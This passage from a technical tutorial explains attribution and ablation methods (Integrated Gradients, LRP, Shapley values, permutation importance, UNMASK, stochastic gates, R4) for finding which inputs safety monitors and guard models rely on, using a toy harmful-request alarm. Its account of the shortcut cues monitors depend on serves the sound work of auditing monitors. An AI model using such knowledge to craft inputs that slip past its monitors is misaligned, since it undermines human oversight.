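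Tests on images have had mixed results. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), averaging 50 copies raised from 0.556 to 0.789 the share of images in which the highest-scoring point lay on the object. Achtibat and colleagues instead measured how well the scores predicted the effect of replacing parts of the image, and found that SmoothGrad did no better than random scores on an image transformer.

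### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The method adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, so it also covers the region before the output levelled off. The path is a straight line, and α is the fraction of it already covered:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores always add up to the change in output, F(x) − F(x′). When α increases slightly, each input moves in proportion to x_i − x′_i, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i. Adding up that rate over the path gives the total change in output, and each input's part of that total is its score.

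For the toy monitor with an all-zero baseline, k = t = r = α at every point on the path. While α is below 1/2, the sum k + t = 2α is under the cap and the gradient is (α, α, 2α). After that the cap applies and the gradient is (0, 0, 1). The scores are

k: ∫₀^½ α dα = 1/8 = 0.125

t: the same, 0.125

r: ∫₀^½ 2α dα + ∫_½^1 1 dα = 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75

They sum to 1, which is the change from a score of 0 to a score of 1.

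A program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path, each requiring a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output and using more points if they don't.

Other paths from the baseline to the input give scores with the same total but divide it differently among the inputs. If r rises to 1 first, and then k and t rise together, the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0). If k and t rise first, they are (0, 0, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated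 Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gave four new sets of conditions that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. These proofs identify the conditions a user accepts by choosing the method, but they don't establish that those conditions suit an investigation of a particular monitor.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output score and divides it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015. The amount being divided is called relevance, and its total is meant to stay the same from layer to layer. In a layer of weighted sums, each unit j passes its relevance R_j back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

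R_i = Σ_j ( x_i·w_ij / (Σ_k x_k·w_kj + ε) ) × R_j

The small number ε prevents division by zero. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get relevances of 6 and 2. Relevance passes unchanged through any function of a single number. When two numbers are multiplied, Achtibat and colleagues' version gives each number half of the relevance.

For the toy monitor, these rules first divide the score of 1 equally between r and the capped sum. The capped sum's 1/2 passes through the cap unchanged, and k and t share it equally, so k and t each get 0.25 and r gets 0.5. The flat part of the cap doesn't affect the scores because the rule for functions of a single number ignores the slope.

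Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs one forward and one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes it as gradient times input, with altered rules for the backward pass.

The main theoretical weakness of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is that two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, LRP assigns 12 to the 4 and splits the other 12 equally between the 2 and the 3, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, the scores are (12, 6, 6). Setting any factor to zero lowers the output by 24 in both networks, so the scores differ only because of the order of multiplication. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values don't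 have this problem.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value's average over all orders of adding the inputs can be written as a formula. Let v(S) be the score when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. For n inputs, the value of input i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( v(S with i added) − v(S) )

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i, and the fraction in square brackets is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

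Three features have six possible orders. In the toy monitor, the score goes from 0 to 1 at the moment when r and at least one of k and t are on:

| Order | Feature that raises the score |
|---|---|
| k, t, r | r |
| t, k, r | r |
| k, r, t | r |
| t, r, k | r |
| r, k, t | k |
| r, t, k | t |

The Shapley values are therefore (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Like Integrated Gradients, they add up to the change in output.

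Calculating Shapley values exactly needs no backward passes, but it requires scoring every subset of the inputs. This takes 256 forward passes for the eight channels of the EXL-50U alarm and about 10⁴⁸ for its 160 separate readings, which is impossible. Researchers can instead average over a random sample of the orders in which inputs can be added, using about one forward pass per input for each order. Fifty orders for a 100-token prompt would take about 5,000 passes.

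SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) is a family of approximations to Shapley values. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, scores a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear model to the results. SHAP usually replaces the single baseline with a set of real cases, called background samples, and averages over them. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), for example, used 200. A variant that needs less computation averages gradients at points between a baseline and the input, much as Integrated Gradients does. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) includes this variant in its comparison.

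The computation that Shapley values require has limited their use on language models. *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores* (2024) found sampled Shapley values more faithful than the other methods it tested on the chatbot Vicuna, but the test covered only 100 cases per data set to limit computation. Achtibat and colleagues ran KernelSHAP on an image transformer but not on the larger language models, where it would have taken too much computation.

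The table compares the costs and the toy monitor's scores.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Scores for (k, t, r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| SmoothGrad, N copies, noise of 0.5 | N | N | about (0.08, 0.08, 0.97) |
| Integrated Gradients, m steps | m | m | (0.125, 0.125, 0.75) |
| LRP | 1 | 1 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) |
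| Shapley values, exact | 2ⁿ | 0 | (1/6, 1/6, 2/3) |
| Shapley values, M sampled orders | about M × n | 0 | close to the exact values |

Measured times follow the same pattern. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed several methods on movie reviews, using a Llama model with eight billion weights. The gradient and gradient times input each took 0.63 seconds per review, and Integrated Gradients took 6.45 seconds. Two methods that repeatedly replace or blank out tokens took 17.5 and 45.2 seconds.

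### Why correct calculations disagree

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide the credit for the same alarm differently because they measure the effects of different changes. The gradient measures the effect of a slight change to the finished text, and only a slight change to r would matter. Integrated Gradients measures the effect of increasing all three features together from nothing. Halfway along this path, k and t have already reached the cap, so r alone accounts for the remaining rise. Shapley values measure the effect of switching features on completely, one after another, in a random order.

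Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ much more than they do here. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline. Shapley values attribute 1/2 to each input, because the output rises only when the second input is switched on, and either input can be second. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

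The type of input can make one method more suitable than another. A plasma current can take any value between its baseline and its present reading, so the intermediate points that Integrated Gradients uses have a physical meaning. A keyword is either in the text or not, so its intermediate values don't correspond to any real text. The Shapley method avoids these values because it includes or excludes each feature entirely, but it can still produce unnatural combinations of features.

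This kind of disagreement disappears in a linear monitor. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* compares scores for a linear probe whose 32,768 inputs are features extracted from a language model's activations. For this probe, Integrated Gradients scores each input as its weight times its distance from the baseline. Multiplying the gradient by that distance gives the same score, and so do Shapley values if the baseline is the input's average value. Someone explaining a linear probe can therefore use almost any of these methods but has to choose the baseline carefully.

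None of these scores directly predicts the effect of deleting a feature. Deleting only the keyword would leave the toy alarm on, even though Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both give the keyword some credit. The keyword's gradient score of 0 happens to match that result, but the monitor still relies on the keyword in texts without the tag.

### Text and the choice of baseline

For text, gradient methods score each number in a token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the token, and researchers combine these scores into one per token. Summing gradient times input keeps the sign, so a token can count for or against an alarm. Taking the overall size of the gradient loses the sign, so the two methods can rank tokens differently even though they use the same backward pass.

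Absence is harder to represent in text than in images or sensor data. A black image can stand for an image with nothing in it, but a blank space in a sentence may change its grammar and meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero embedding, which corresponds to no real token, as the baseline for text. They argued that this works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero. The points between that baseline and the prompt don't correspond to real text either, so Integrated Gradients relies on the monitor's behaviour on inputs that no user could type.

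A different baseline can reverse the ranking. If the toy monitor's baseline is a harmless request for help, such as a question about baking a cake, r is already 1 at the baseline and gets no credit, while k and t get 0.5 each under both Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. If the baseline is a question about the history of explosives, with the keyword and tag but no request for help to act, r gets all the credit.

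Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero, but this doesn't help choose among the three baselines used here, which all score exactly zero. They also recommend that the baseline contain no signal, which would favour the all-zero one. Following that rule wouldn't explain why a monitor blocked one request for help and allowed another. The harmless request is the better baseline for that comparison. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) described the choice of baseline as an open research question.

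SHAP averages over background samples, so its scores depend on which samples the developer chooses. If half the toy monitor's background texts have none of the three features and the other half are harmless requests for help, the averaged Shapley values are 1/3 for every feature. Adding more harmless requests to the background set would make r the lowest-ranked feature without changing the monitor.

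Scoring a guard model's input also requires choosing which text to blank out, because the input can include a safety policy and instructions as well as the user's words. Blanking out everything would produce scores that mix the effect of the prompt with the effect of the instructions. Keeping the fixed text and changing only the prompt gives scores for the user's words under that policy. Sundararajan and colleagues did something similar for their translation network, keeping the markers for the start and end of the sentence.

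### Relevance propagation in transformers

Transformers contain operations that the original LRP rules do not handle well, including those in *attention* layers, which combine information from different tokens. An attention layer compares pairs of tokens, uses the softmax function to turn the results into weights that add up to 1, and multiplies those weights by numbers that represent each token's content. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations for transformers used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the other main blocks.

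Achtibat and colleagues' method, AttnLRP, has a rule for each operation. At the multiplication, half the relevance goes to the attention weights and half to the content. At the softmax, an input x_i with output s_i receives

R_i = x_i × ( R_i^out − s_i Σ_j R_j^out )

where R^out is the relevance arriving from the layer above. The softmax produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so the rule lets part of the relevance disappear instead of assigning it to an input. The scores therefore need not add up to the output, and the simple check available for Integrated Gradients is lost.

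Normalisation layers rescale each token's numbers to a standard size, so doubling all the numbers barely changes the output. As a result, the positive and negative contributions in gradient times input nearly cancel, and a rule based on the gradient at that point would lose more than 99% of the relevance. AttnLRP avoids this by treating the rescaling factor as a constant, following CP-LRP, an earlier method by Ali and colleagues.

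Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing tokens in order of their scores and recording how the output changed. If the token scores are good, the output should change quickly when the highest-ranked tokens are replaced first and slowly when the lowest-ranked are replaced first. The faithfulness score is the area between the two curves. On movie reviews with the seven-billion-weight LLaMA 2, AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72, Integrated Gradients 1.23, SmoothGrad 0.25 and gradient times input 0.12. Random token scores gave −0.01. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and Integrated Gradients 4.05, while SmoothGrad did worse than random at −2.22.

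The number of passes AttnLRP needs does not grow with the number of tokens, though each pass takes longer on a longer text. A common way to save memory adds a second forward pass. Methods that blank out one token at a time need one forward pass per token.

AttnLRP's lead depends partly on the test. You et al. compared it with CP-LRP on BERT, a smaller language model trained to classify reviews. CP-LRP sends no relevance through the attention weights or the softmax, and its scores agreed better with the effect of removing each token separately. The benefit came mainly from the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's treatment of attention could be more useful in the earlier ones. CP-LRP, though cruder, may therefore be better for finding which single word to delete to stop an alarm.

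The best rules also vary between models. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) analyses models trained on gene-activity data, and uses AttnLRP's rules for those based on Pythia and scGPT but not for one based on Gemma 2. Writing rules by hand for every new design is laborious. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this by propagating relevance through the record of operations that standard software already keeps to calculate gradients.

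*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method. It starts with the direction in the model's internal space that raises the score of a chosen output token. It carries that direction back through the layers, holding the activations from the forward pass fixed, then multiplies the result at each input token by that token's embedding. This takes one forward and one backward pass. The method could be applied to a guard model by choosing "unsafe" as the output token.

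They tested it on Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights by setting token embeddings to zero. Their total score compares the probability of the correct answer when only the top-ranked tokens remain with its probability when those tokens are gone, so higher is better:

| Method | Questions about a passage | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 29.15 | 1.69 |
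| Integrated Gradients | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weights | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The plain gradient did worse than random scores on both tasks, so it is a poor choice for explaining a text monitor, even though it takes little compute. The new method beat averaged attention weights by a small margin on questions about a passage and by a large one on reviews. Jantsch and colleagues did not include AttnLRP in this comparison, so their results don't show whether it or the new method is more faithful.

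## What can be learned by removing, shuffling or pruning inputs?

Attribution scores only estimate how an input affects the output. A developer can measure the effect directly through *ablation*, which means replacing the input with a neutral value and recording how much the output changes. Ablation requires only the ability to run the monitor, so it works on sensor alarms, guard models and probes.

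A developer can test whether the current monitor uses an input by changing that input and leaving the network alone. Testing whether a new monitor could do without the input requires deleting it from the training data and training again. The two tests can give different answers, as in the example of the two agreeing sensors. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, call a fixed model's dependence on an input *model reliance*, and the loss of accuracy after retraining without it *algorithm reliance*.

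### Removing inputs from the toy monitor

Suppose a text has all three features of the toy monitor F = min(1, k + t) × r, so that k = t = r = 1. Setting features to 0 gives these scores:

| Features removed | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | min(1, 1 + 1) × 1 | 1 |
| k | min(1, 0 + 1) × 1 | 1 |
| t | min(1, 1 + 0) × 1 | 1 |
| k and t | min(1, 0 + 0) × 1 | 0 |
| r | min(1, 1 + 1) × 0 | 0 |

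The keyword and the tag each look unimportant while the other is there, but a monitor without either would score every text 0.

Backward elimination avoids this mistake by measuring again after each deletion. Another way to avoid it is to remove related inputs as a group, such as every word in a prompt that refers to a weapon, or all 20 consecutive readings of one channel in the EXL-50U alarm. The developer has to choose the groups in advance because there are too many possible groups to test. A 100-token prompt has 4,950 pairs of tokens and 161,700 sets of three.

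### Permutation importance and model reliance

An ablation on one text describes the monitor's behaviour on that text only. Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for a method called random forests, covers a whole data set:

1. Run the monitor on N labelled cases and calculate its average error.
2. Shuffle the values of one input among the cases, leaving the other inputs and the labels in place.
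3. Run the monitor on the shuffled cases and calculate the average error again.
4. Subtract the original error from the new one.

If L measures the error on one case, the importance of input j is

I_j = (1/N) Σ_n L(y_n, f(x_n with x_j shuffled)) − (1/N) Σ_n L(y_n, f(x_n))

Shuffling replaces each value with a real value from another case, so the developer doesn't have to choose a single baseline.

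Fisher and colleagues divide the two errors instead of subtracting them:

model reliance = error with the input switched / original error

If a monitor misjudges 4% of cases normally and 12% after the switch, its model reliance on that input is 12/4, or 3. A value of 1 means that the switch doesn't change the error rate. The value can fall below 1, for example if the monitor treats a sign of safety as a sign of danger. The ratio is undefined if the monitor makes no errors on the test data before the switch, but the difference between the two error rates can still be used.

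A single random shuffle gives a somewhat random result. To avoid this, Fisher and colleagues pair each case with the input value from every other case and average over all n(n − 1) combinations:

switched error = 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} L(y_j, f(input of interest from case i, other inputs from case j))

For 1,000 cases, this takes 999,000 runs of the monitor. Splitting the cases into two halves and swapping the input between them gives an estimate with fewer runs.

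Shuffling can detect reliance that blanking misses. Suppose half the toy monitor's texts have both the keyword and the tag, and the other half have neither. Half the texts in each group contain a request for help, and every label is correct. Setting k to 0 never changes a score here. Shuffling k also puts the keyword into texts that lacked it. The score wrongly rises to 1 if a text has no tag (half of them), contains a request (half of those) and receives the keyword (half again), so the error is 1/8. Shuffling only the tag also gives 1/8. Shuffling the keyword and tag as a pair gives 1/4, as does shuffling the request.

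Like Moody and Utans's score, permutation importance measures the effect on accuracy, so it can miss changes in predictions that help as often as they hurt. Fisher and colleagues mention a variant that counts changes in predictions whether or not they affect the error. This variant comes closer to measuring reliance.

### Retraining without an input

In leave-one-out retraining, a developer trains one network on all the inputs and another on all but one, then compares their errors. Fisher and colleagues point out that the result depends on two models, so it doesn't measure how much either one relies on the omitted input. In the toy data, retraining without the keyword doesn't increase the error, and neither does retraining without the tag, because each predicts the other perfectly. The result is still useful for deciding whether to pay for an expensive sensor.

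Many different monitors may fit the same data almost equally well. Fisher and colleagues therefore also define *model class reliance*, the range of model reliance among all models of a given type whose error is within a small margin ε of a reference model's:

[ lowest model reliance, highest model reliance ] among models with error ≤ reference error + ε

If even the highest value is low, developers can drop the input from any good model with little loss of performance. If the lowest value is high, every good model depends on the input. Reliance on either of the two agreeing sensors can range from none to complete, so developers cannot tell from the data alone which sensor a particular monitor uses.

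Such a range can still help outsiders study a model they cannot inspect. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary score of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, by fitting their own models to its published predictions. They concluded that race, sex and inputs that stand in for them were probably not the dominant factors. Their conclusion assumes that at least one of their accurate models relied on those inputs as much as COMPAS did. Calculating the range for neural networks remained an open problem, so the method doesn't yet extend to guard models.

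### Inputs unlike any seen in training

The toy monitor's 1/8 for the keyword comes entirely from texts with the keyword but no tag, and the data contain no such texts. Training does little to constrain a network's output on combinations missing from the training data, so that output may be arbitrary. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou made this objection to shuffling in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), and it also applies to blanking out words.

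Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show how large the distortion can be. They trained several models on 506 records to predict house prices from 13 inputs. In a linear model with added terms for pairs of inputs, a zoning variable had an importance of about 220 under ordinary shuffling. Always predicting the average price would have given a squared error of only about 84, so the shuffled inputs must have produced some absurd predictions. When they restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the importance fell to 0.72. SHAP also used absurd predictions, some as low as −1,000, to explain the prediction for a house with a recorded value of 8.8.

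Ordinary shuffling distorted the results less for other models. For a neural network, the same two inputs ranked highest with and without the restriction, although ordinary shuffling made one of them look about four times as important. The results for a random forest barely changed.

*Conditional replacement*, which Borgonovo and colleagues used here, applies the observational approach to shuffling, so the new values fit the other inputs. One version predicts the input from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, and adds them back to the predictions. For example, a plasma current would stay near the value predicted from the other channels. Borgonovo and colleagues first rescale every input to follow a bell curve and convert the new values back afterwards, which keeps them within the observed range. They prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if a statistical model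 called the Gaussian copula describes how the inputs vary together. The method requires an extra model for each input, and its results depend on that model.

Like observational Shapley values, conditional replacement does not measure reliance. Borgonovo and colleagues simulated an output that was the weighted sum of ten inputs, two of which had a weight of 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. Conditional replacement should give each of these two an importance of 0.033, compared with 0.167 if they were independent. The weights are the same in both cases, so 0.167 is the better measure of reliance. Borgonovo and colleagues treat 0.033 as the true value because it measures the information that only that input carries. Ordinary shuffling came close to 0.167 for a linear model and a neural network, so the unfamiliar inputs it creates did little harm there. In the toy data, conditional replacement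 would give the keyword no importance, because the tag always determines whether the keyword is present.

A developer can instead use *natural counterfactuals*, which are pairs of realistic cases that differ in the feature of interest. For example, a developer can edit a prompt into another that a person might have written. A developer can also retrain the network on inputs with the feature removed, as in the remove-and-retrain benchmark, so that such inputs resemble its training data. However, the results then describe the retrained network, not the original.

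Ordinary shuffling is still worth doing for a deployed monitor, since faults and attacks can produce strange inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues suggest comparing the spread of predictions before and after shuffling, because extreme predictions are a sign of trouble. An alarm probability always lies between 0 and 1, so this check is more informative when applied to the value before the final sigmoid.

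### Masking tokens in text

With text, the simplest ablation masks one token at a time. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, use it to find words that make a language model refuse harmful requests. They take a refusal the model has already written, replace one token of the request with a neutral mask, and measure how much the probability of that refusal changes. The score for token i is

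S_i = | (1/|A|) Σ_{t in A} ( log p(y_t | request with token i masked) − log p(y_t | request) ) |

Here A is the set of positions in the refusal and y_t is the token at position t. The model's earlier reasoning and the preceding refusal tokens stay fixed. Since the refusal is already written, one forward pass gives the probabilities of all its tokens. A request of L tokens therefore takes L + 1 passes, one for the original and one for each masked version. Liu and colleagues average the scores over three ways of formatting the request, so a 100-token request takes 303 passes. For a guard model, the single verdict "unsafe" could replace the refusal.

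The formula takes an absolute value, so a word that makes refusal less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely. Masking one token at a time also misses pairs like the toy monitor's keyword and tag. Liu and colleagues treat high-scoring words only as possible shortcuts.

They had a language model write harmless requests containing those words, such as questions about defending a system against an attack. They chose this over masking the words during training, which would break the grammar and meaning of the request. To remove the standard formatting around a request, they blocked the model's attention to the formatting tokens.

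### Proposing and testing cues with UNMASK

Masking scores individual tokens, but a monitor may respond to the length of a text or to a combination of words. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automated way to propose such cues and test whether a classifier uses them. In the main test, the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither.

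The procedure first shows unlabelled training examples to a language model, which proposes surface patterns and writes each as a short program that returns true or false. For example, a program might return true when the second sentence contains the word "never". A second language model checks the programs against examples, and the first rewrites any that are wrong.

Ravuru and Srivastava then use Fisher's exact test to find the patterns associated with a label. The test calculates how likely such an association would be by chance, and they correct for testing many patterns at once. They repeat the test on held-out examples and keep the ten best patterns. In their data, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" is present.

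To find out whether the classifier uses a cue, the next stage examines cases in which the cue and the true label conflict. If "never" suggests a contradiction, the useful examples contain "never" but are not contradictions. A classifier that relies on the word should still predict a contradiction unusually often. If p₁ is the rate of such predictions among n₁ conflicting examples, and p₀ is the rate among n₀ examples without the cue, the two-proportion test calculates

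z = (p₁ − p₀) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀) )

where p is the rate in both groups combined. Suppose a guard model flags 120 of 1,000 harmless prompts containing "exploit" and 60 of 1,000 harmless prompts without it. Then p₁ = 0.12, p₀ = 0.06, p = 0.09 and z is about 4.7, well above the 1.64 needed for significance at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

The extra alarms might still come from something that tends to accompany the word, such as talk of hacking. A language model therefore makes a small edit that removes the cue but keeps the true label. The pattern's program checks that the cue is gone, a different language model checks the label, and edits that fail either check are retried. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if the edits lower the average probability of the associated label by more than a small threshold and the drop is significant in a paired test.

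In all three training runs, edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten cues and that RoBERTa, a similar language model, relied on six. The confirmed cues included negation and a large word overlap between the two sentences. Three cues for contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa. A cue that combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second had an odds ratio of 10.01 in the data, yet neither classifier used it. The strength of a cue's association in the data is therefore a poor guide to whether a classifier relies on it.

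On online comments labelled toxic or harmless, the edits confirmed all ten cues for both classifiers. Six of the ten involved the names of demographic groups. Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained BERT's last layer on data balanced for the confirmed cues. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and demographic group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%.

On film reviews, by contrast, the edits confirmed none of five testable cues in one data set and none of eight in another, although the cues were words strongly associated with positive or negative reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the sentiment that the classifier is meant to detect. The result shows only that these particular words had little effect beyond the sentiment they conveyed. The classifier may still rely on negative words, because an edit that must keep a review negative can replace one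 negative word with another.

The edits are also imperfect. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. An edit can change other properties of a text, and the standard procedure removes several cues together if they occur in the same text. For the toy monitor, removing k and t together would credit both with the full drop from 1 to 0, while removing each alone would credit neither. On the toxic comments, one cue no longer passed on BERT when the edit had to leave the other cues in place.

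### Removing a cue inside the network

Developers can also remove a cue from the activations instead of the input. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, tested this on image classifiers that use shortcuts, such as identifying a bird partly by whether the background is land or water. They ran each classifier on an image and on a matching image without the cue. At one layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the matching image, then let the network finish. The proportion of the cue's effect that this removes is

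W_l = ( z(image) − z(image with the replacement at layer l) ) / ( z(image) − z(image without the cue) )

where z is the score of the class that the network originally predicted. A value of 1 means that the replacement removes the whole effect, and 0 means that it removes none.

The replacement worked well in early layers, but in 86% to 93% of cases W_l fell to a low level in deeper layers and stayed there. The median depth of this drop was 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the data and classifier type. By that depth, information about the cue had spread to other locations, so removing it from the original one no longer reversed its effect on the prediction.

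A small effect from masking a feature in a late layer is weak evidence that a monitor ignores that feature. The same is probably true of a probe that reads activations from a late layer of a language model, because attention layers copy information between tokens. Blanking one word's activations just before the probe may leave traces of that word in the activations of other tokens. Deleting the word from the prompt and rerunning the model removes its influence everywhere, though the edited prompt may be less natural.

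In the image experiments, erasing the background with an editing tool cut accuracy from 98.1% to 93.0% for birds in their usual surroundings. Wang and Lu also trained a small network to fill in cue-free activations at a layer chosen for each image. This kept accuracy at 97.2% and moved predictions closer to those for images without the cue. The method is useful for correcting a classifier, but someone must mark the cue first.

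### Pruning during training

Some methods choose the inputs while the network trains, so developers don't have to repeat the training for every deletion. Lemhadri and colleagues' method, *LassoNet* (2019), gives each input a direct connection to the output as well as the usual connections through hidden units. With θ_j for the direct weight of input j and w_jk for its weight to hidden unit k, training minimises

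error + λ Σ_j |θ_j|, while keeping |w_jk| ≤ M·|θ_j| for every k

The penalty λ pushes the direct weights towards zero, and M limits how large the other weights can be relative to them. When an input's direct weight θ_j reaches zero, all other weights leaving that input must be zero too, so the input can no longer affect the score.

Stochastic gates, which Yamada and colleagues introduced in *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018), multiply each input by a random number between 0 and 1:

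g_j = max(0, min(1, η_j + e_j))

Training adjusts η_j, while e_j is random noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A penalty on the expected number of open gates pushes training to close gates the network doesn't need. The probability that gate j is open is Φ(η_j/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, a gate with η_j = 0.5 is open 84% of the time, and one with η_j = −0.5 is open 16% of the time. After training, the noise is removed. *GRAFT* (2026), which applies the method to predicting survival times, then uses max(0, min(1, η_j)) as the fixed gate, so these two gates become 0.5 and 0.

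*Unveiling the Power of Sparse Neural Networks for Feature Selection* (Atashgahi, Liu et al., 2024) found that some gate probabilities shrank to small values but not to exactly zero, so every input still contributed to the output. A developer who uses gates must therefore set a cutoff, close any gates below it completely and test the network again. On a set of handwritten digits, LassoNet needed about 370 trillion arithmetic operations, compared with 64 trillion for stochastic gates.

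Atashgahi and colleagues judged each method by training a separate classifier on the 100 inputs that method chose. This shows how informative the inputs are, but not how much the original network relied on them.

A closed gate guarantees that an input cannot affect the pruned monitor's score, because it multiplies that input by zero. This is useful for named sensors and activation dimensions, but less so for text, because a fixed gate on the fifth token would apply to different words in different prompts. *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023) uses a second network to set the gates according to the context, but developers still have to tune the penalty, often by repeated trials.

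### Training a network to ignore a feature

If developers already know which feature is a shortcut, they can penalise its use without deleting it. The method known as "right for the right reasons", or R3, requires a mask m that marks the irrelevant parts of each training case. It adds a penalty on the gradient in those parts:

error + λ·‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖² + β·‖weights‖²

The operator ⊙ multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding entry of the mask. The last term keeps the weights small.

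Saturation can make this penalty ineffective. Suppose a developer wanted the toy monitor to ignore both k and t. At k = t = r = 1, the penalty would be 0, but if k and t both fell to 0.4, each derivative would be 1. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) therefore use a method called R4, which penalises the largest masked gradient found within a set distance of the training case when only the masked features are changed.

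Finding that largest gradient exactly is impractical for large networks. One version, Adv-R4, searches for it step by step and may underestimate it. Another, Cert-R4, calculates an upper limit on it for the whole region. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the group of cases where it did worst, which shows how well it performs when a shortcut points to the wrong answer.

| Data | Ordinary training | R3 | Adv-R4 | Cert-R4 |
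|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with an artificial shortcut | 22.4% | 85.4% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Film reviews with an artificial shortcut | 0.1% | 64.7% | 83.0% | No result |
| Skin lesions | 51.7% | 63.0% | 66.7% | 71.5% |
| Plants | 52.5% | 64.8% | 79.2% | 82.3% |

A third version, which tries random points, did best on skin lesions at 78.2%. Some results varied widely between training runs (the standard deviation for Adv-R4 on film reviews was 12 percentage points), so small differences in the table mean little. R3 lowered average accuracy on skin lesions from 82.0% to 72.5%, while all the versions of R4 raised it.

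Ghitu and colleagues report that masks on only 20% of the training examples can be enough, which saves work because people usually have to draw them. A mask covers only the shortcuts that someone has already identified. Training with the penalty also produces a new network, so developers need to repeat the removal tests on it to find out what it relies on instead.

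## Why do interactions between inputs mislead methods that give each input one score?

Attribution methods and removal tests usually give one number for how much a monitor depends on an input. This works well if the input always has the same effect. But two inputs *interact* if the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and then one number for each can be badly misleading. In the toy monitor, for example, removing the keyword has an effect only if the tag is absent.

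The exclusive-or function is an extreme case. Suppose an alarm reads the positions of two valves, a and b, each 1 if open and 0 if closed, and danger means that exactly one of them is open. The alarm's score is

f = a + b − 2ab

Suppose an alarm monitors two valves and outputs 1 if exactly one is open and 0 otherwise. Opening or closing either valve always changes the output, so the alarm relies on both as much as possible. Yet several common methods give both valves a score of zero.

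### Exclusive-or worked through

The derivative of f with respect to a is 1 − 2b. It is +1 when b is closed, because opening a then sets off the alarm, and −1 when b is open, because opening a then switches it off. If all four combinations are equally common, the derivative averages 0, but its absolute value averages 1. The results for b are the same by symmetry.

Shapley values cancel in a similar way. Suppose both valves are open and the baseline has both closed. If a opens first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and b then lowers it back to 0. If b opens first, b gets the +1 and a gets the −1, so each valve averages 0. Integrated Gradients also gives each valve 0, because the derivative for each valve along the straight path is 1 − 2α, which averages 0 as α goes from 0 to 1.

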